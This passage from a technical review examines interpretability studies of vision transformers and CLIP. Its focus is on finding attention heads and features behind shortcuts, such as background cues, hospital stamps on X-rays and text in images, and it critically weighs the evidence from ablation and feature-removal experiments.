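| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The result for ViT-L is good evidence that these heads carry background information. In ViT-B, their advantage over random heads is only five points, and ViT-H still does worse than random guessing between two classes.

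The method counts only what a head adds directly to the output, so it misses a head that passes information about the background to a later head. Position i is where the information is stored, but the information may have come from another position.

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the manual reading of descriptions with a comparison between the heads that contribute most when the model misclassifies birds on mismatched backgrounds and those that contribute most when it classifies such birds correctly. This requires background labels, or at least predicted ones.

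### A head that attends to stamps on X-rays

Hospitals often stamp X-rays with codes or patient details, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for heads that attend to such stamps. They ran chest X-rays from a public Covid-19 collection through a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet photographs, and examined the class token's attention to the 196 patches in each of the model's 144 heads.

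Three heads had unusually concentrated attention, as measured by entropy. One of them, head 10 of layer 8 (L8H10), put 0.346 of its attention on a single patch, while the highest value for any other head was 0.124. The patch was in the top left corner, over the letters "D CLINO".

That figure comes from the first X-ray they examined. For each of 200 X-rays, they divided the head's mean attention in the top left 3 by 3 block of patches by its mean attention in the central 6 by 6 block, which they took to be the lungs. They called an image spurious if this ratio was above 2, and 123 images (62 percent) met that threshold.

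The mean ratio was 57.5 in the spurious group and 0.77 in the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report that this difference is highly significant, but they had used the same ratio to form the groups, so the test was bound to find a difference. In the spurious group, the nine corner patches received an average of 0.0164 of the head's attention each, or about 15 percent in total. That is three times an even share, but far less than the first image suggests. The ratios are so high largely because the head gives almost no attention to the centre.

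To test whether the stamp draws the head's attention, they inpainted the corner, filling it with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images (79 percent). Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the spurious group and hardly changed in the others (0.99).

They found similar heads in other settings:

| Model | Images | Head | Ratio above 2 | Mean ratio, spurious group | Mean ratio, others |
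|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Covid-19 collection | L8H10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B | NIH ChestX-ray14 | L8H10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base | Covid-19 collection | L9H2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| ViT-L | Covid-19 collection | L8H8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The NIH result is a real replication because it tests a head that had already been chosen. The DeiT and ViT-L results come from new searches over all the heads, so they show only that each model has some head of this kind.

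Finally, they set heads to zero in two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on X-rays. One chooses among five findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and the other detects only pneumonia. If the heads carried a shortcut, setting them to zero should change more predictions in the spurious group. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Heads removed | Classifier | All images | Spurious group | Others | p |
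|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | Five findings | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.340 |
| L8H10 | Pneumonia | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.435 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | Five findings | 10.0 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 0.532 |

Ablation had no specific effect on the spurious group. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the stamp's signal redundantly, so removing a few of them changes nothing. They call the shortcut "completely invisible to output-level evaluation" and say it could cause failures when a hospital with different stamps uses the model.

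### Whether there is a hidden shortcut

A simpler explanation fits the null result equally well. The head may attend to the stamp without the diagnosis depending on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the signal can't be weak because inpainting proved it was there. But inpainting showed that the corner's content affects the head's attention, and they don't report whether inpainting also changed the diagnosis.

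The most informative test would be to compare the classifiers' answers with and without the stamp, and the researchers already had both versions of every image. If the answers are the same, these images show no sign of a shortcut. If the answers change when the stamp is removed but not when the heads are removed, redundancy is the likely explanation.

The head comes from a model trained on ordinary photographs, so it can't have learned its behaviour from hospital labels. Such photographs often contain text, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features for letters and numerals in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. A medical classifier could still start to use an inherited head as a shortcut during fine-tuning.

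Muhumuza and Kalenzi also fine-tuned the model on 200 X-rays and suggest that this may entrench the behaviour, but the evidence is weak. When they trained only the last two layers, the share of spurious images fell from 61.5 to 61.0 percent. The training can't have caused this change, because attention in layer 8 doesn't depend on later layers. When they trained all layers, the share rose to 62.5 percent, two more images than at the start, while the mean ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head's behaviour clearly survived, but such a short training run on so few images may have changed the model very little.

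The ablations are also a weak test of redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose L7H2 and L9H3 for their concentrated attention and don't show that either attends to stamps. They also don't report whether L8H10 still attends to corners in the two fine-tuned classifiers. Removing L8H10 changed only about six predictions in the spurious group and four in the other, so the test could have missed a true difference of several percentage points.

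### Heads that read text in CLIP

Ablation can reveal heads that read text if a model relies on them. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that let misleading text on a photograph change CLIP's answer. They added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and ranked heads by the share of their patch attention that fell on the text. Working down the ranking, they blocked each head from writing to the class token and kept the change if it improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point.

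The final sets contained at most 10.1 percent of a model's heads. In five sizes of CLIP, removing these heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text by 17 to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues had used such photographs to choose the heads, so a fairer test is a separate set of real photographs with misleading text, where accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points.

The head with the highest text score in CLIP ViT-B also attended more strongly to patches in some ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in those patches. This makes it more plausible that L8H10 responds to stamps. Adding text to skin photographs also reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier by up to 22 percent, and removing text heads recovered much of the loss.

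Learning to read text in images often helps CLIP match them with their captions. Learning to read stamps would help an X-ray classifier only if the stamps predict disease in its training data. Hufe and colleagues also removed up to a tenth of CLIP's heads, while the X-ray study removed three of 144, so other heads in the X-ray classifier may duplicate what those three did.

Dyslexify ranks heads by their attention weights, which leave out the value vectors. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measure the length of the vector that a head writes to the class token:

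φ = ‖(Σₜ aₜvₜ) W_O‖

Here vₜ is the value vector of token t, and W_O is the head's part of the output map. They use φ to suppress text heads only when the heads write unusually long vectors. They choose the heads by training a sparse dictionary for each one and checking whether the text patches' value vectors drive its features. Averaged over five CLIP models, suppressing these heads on every image raised accuracy on one set of photographs with misleading text from 45.6 to 75.8 percent. Dyslexify reached 63.7 percent on the same set. On another set, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

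Measuring φ on X-rays with and without stamps would show whether L8H10's output changes when a stamp is present, but not whether the diagnosis depends on that change. For that, researchers could measure how much the head's vector moves each diagnosis score. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) describes a way to split the output of other ViTs into such contributions. The measurement would miss effects that pass through later layers, so ablation would still be necessary.

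### Attention artifact or text reader

A single bright patch in a corner also looks like an attention artifact. Muhumuza and Kalenzi didn't report token norms or test a model with registers, so they can't rule this out. The concentrated heads were in layers 7 to 9, and outliers also appear in the middle layers of some other models. But outliers tend to occur in plain patches, unlike the stamp. An outlier would probably also draw attention from several heads, whereas only L8H10 was this concentrated.

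Two of their results seem to conflict. Before inpainting, they replaced the top left 56 by 56 pixels with average grey, and attention to the corner rose. They attribute this to the contrast between the grey square and its surroundings. But the nine patches they measured cover only 48 by 48 pixels, so all nine were uniformly grey and the contrast lay outside them. Earlier layers may have carried information about the square's edge into these tokens. Even so, L8H10 clearly attends to the corner even without text, and a flat grey patch is a plausible place for an outlier.

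Inpainting reduced attention to the corner, as expected if the head responds to text or contrast. But an artifact can also move when the pixels change. If inpainting made the corner as plain as the rest of the background, the artifact could have moved to any of the many similar patches.

Attention to the corner also fell in too many images for the stamp to be the only cause. It fell in 158 images, but only 123 images were spurious, so at least 35 must have come from the other group. Muhumuza and Kalenzi assume that one group has stamps and the other doesn't, but they don't report counting them. They found more contrast in the corners of the spurious images but no significant difference in edge density, which is odd if only one group has text there.

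A few further tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | Stamp affects diagnosis | Head reads stamp, diagnosis ignores it | Attention artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the norm of the corner token entering layer 8 | Probably ordinary | Probably ordinary | Often very high |
| Move the stamp to another corner | Attention follows it | Attention follows it | Attention need not follow |
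| Replace it with another hospital's stamp | Diagnosis can change | Diagnosis stays the same | Diagnosis stays the same |

The norm alone wouldn't show whether the head responds to text, since some patches attract attention without having a high norm. Researchers could test whether it responds to text or to the top left corner by moving the stamp and also trying shapes with similar contrast but no letters.

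### Switching off named features

A head can carry several kinds of information, so removing it may also remove useful content. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a more selective approach that uses sparse autoencoders trained on the tokens of every layer. It links features in neighbouring layers and estimates the importance of each link, from feature u to later feature d, as

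I = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the class's score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median strength of u over the dataset. Suppose raising d by 1 raises m by 2, raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and u is 3 above its median. The link's importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method builds a circuit by starting with the features that matter most in the last layer and working backwards, keeping the most important ones in each layer.

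The study applied this method to seven ImageNet classes for which earlier research had found shortcuts. For each class, the researchers took one image with the cue, kept three features per layer and chose the one that represented the cue. They then switched off these features:

- bird feeder for hummingbird
- graffiti for freight car
- eucalyptus for koala
- water jet for fireboat
- label for hard disc
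- house or river for gondola
- tennis court or player for racket

To measure reliance on the cues, they compared images of the class with images that contain only the cue, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher class score to an image of the class than to an image with only the cue. The average AUC over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an earlier repair method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached 0.917. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848.

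This is better evidence of a shortcut than the X-ray study, because the intervention changed the output in the predicted direction on images with the cue alone. The result is also a partial check on the features' names, which came from the patches and images where each feature was strongest. However, overall accuracy could hide a larger fall in accuracy on the seven classes. A fall of 0.001 corresponds to about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. If all 50 were among the 350 images of these classes, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 14 points. Switching off other features of similar importance would show how much of the improvement is specific to the cues.

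### Searching for shortcuts without annotation

The residual replacement study started from a list of known shortcuts. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to find shortcuts automatically. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict MLP outputs in the same and later layers. Because each feature has fixed input and output weights, they could calculate a weight for how strongly one feature tends to activate another without running the model on any images. They multiplied this weight by how often the two features are active together, since features that never occur together can have a large weight by chance.

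To look for shortcuts, they chose the feature with the most influence on a class and compared every earlier feature in two ways:

1. How strongly does it feed into the class feature?
2. How often are the two active together in images of the class, drawn from ImageNet and two other datasets?

One method classifies a feature as spurious if its connection to a class is strong but it is rarely active in images of that class. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the spurious features it found included graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

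Both results match known shortcuts, but two examples don't show how often the method raises false alarms or misses a cue. It could wrongly flag a rare but legitimate sign of a class, since such a sign can also have a strong connection and seldom be active. It would miss a shortcut that appears in nearly every image of a class, because the rule would count it as causal. For example, if every X-ray of a disease came from one hospital and carried its stamp, the method would not flag the stamp unless the researchers added images from elsewhere. The search still needs images sorted by class and someone to interpret the features.

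Chen and colleagues tested feature removal on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32. They built one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They kept the features shared by both circuits, which should describe birds, and replaced those found in only one circuit with their average values. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
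|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98 | 48 |
| SpLiCE (edits the final image vector) | 97 | 60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99 | 53 |
| Random active features | 100 | 22 |
| Concept circuits | 95 | 71 |

The 23-point gain in accuracy for waterbirds on land is large, and using random features instead made accuracy for that group much worse. But the table leaves out both kinds of bird on water. An edit that only made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also help waterbirds on land and slightly harm landbirds on land. Accuracy for landbirds on water would show whether the edit removed the influence of the background or only shifted answers toward "waterbird". Unlike the search for spurious features, this removal step requires images sorted by background.

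The transcoders model the MLPs and represent attention only indirectly, so they would be a poor tool for finding a head like L8H10.

### What the final class token alone would miss

In Gandelsman and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the final class token alone would not have shown which heads supplied the background. The researchers replaced each head's total contribution, so the experiment didn't use grid positions. Positions were more useful for locating objects. Their map of each position's contribution to a class name overlapped with the true object and background regions by 54.5 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for a raw attention map.

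For the X-rays, researchers could not have found the head or the corner it attends to by examining the final class token, but they could look there for the missing evidence. If a classifier reads only this token, a stamp can affect the diagnosis only by changing the token's final state. Researchers could compare that state with and without the stamp, then check whether the change affects the diagnosis.

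Hufe and colleagues combine the two kinds of analysis. Linear probes on CLIP's class token recovered almost no information about the written word in the early layers, but identified the word with more than 99 percent accuracy at the end. The researchers then used the heads' attention to text patches to find where the information entered. Their repair changes only the class token, so the text remains in the patch tokens, and they note that multimodal models that take these tokens as input may still be vulnerable.

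The two feature studies give less evidence about what the class token alone would have missed. Both trained their dictionaries on class and patch tokens but combined each feature's activity over all positions when building circuits, so the circuits don't show whether the bird feeder feature acted through the patches over the feeder, background patches or the class token. Switching off the feature separately in the class token and in the patch tokens would help distinguish these routes. Chen and colleagues' comparison with SpLiCE suggests that edits inside the network can work better than edits to the final vector, but the two methods also choose concepts differently.
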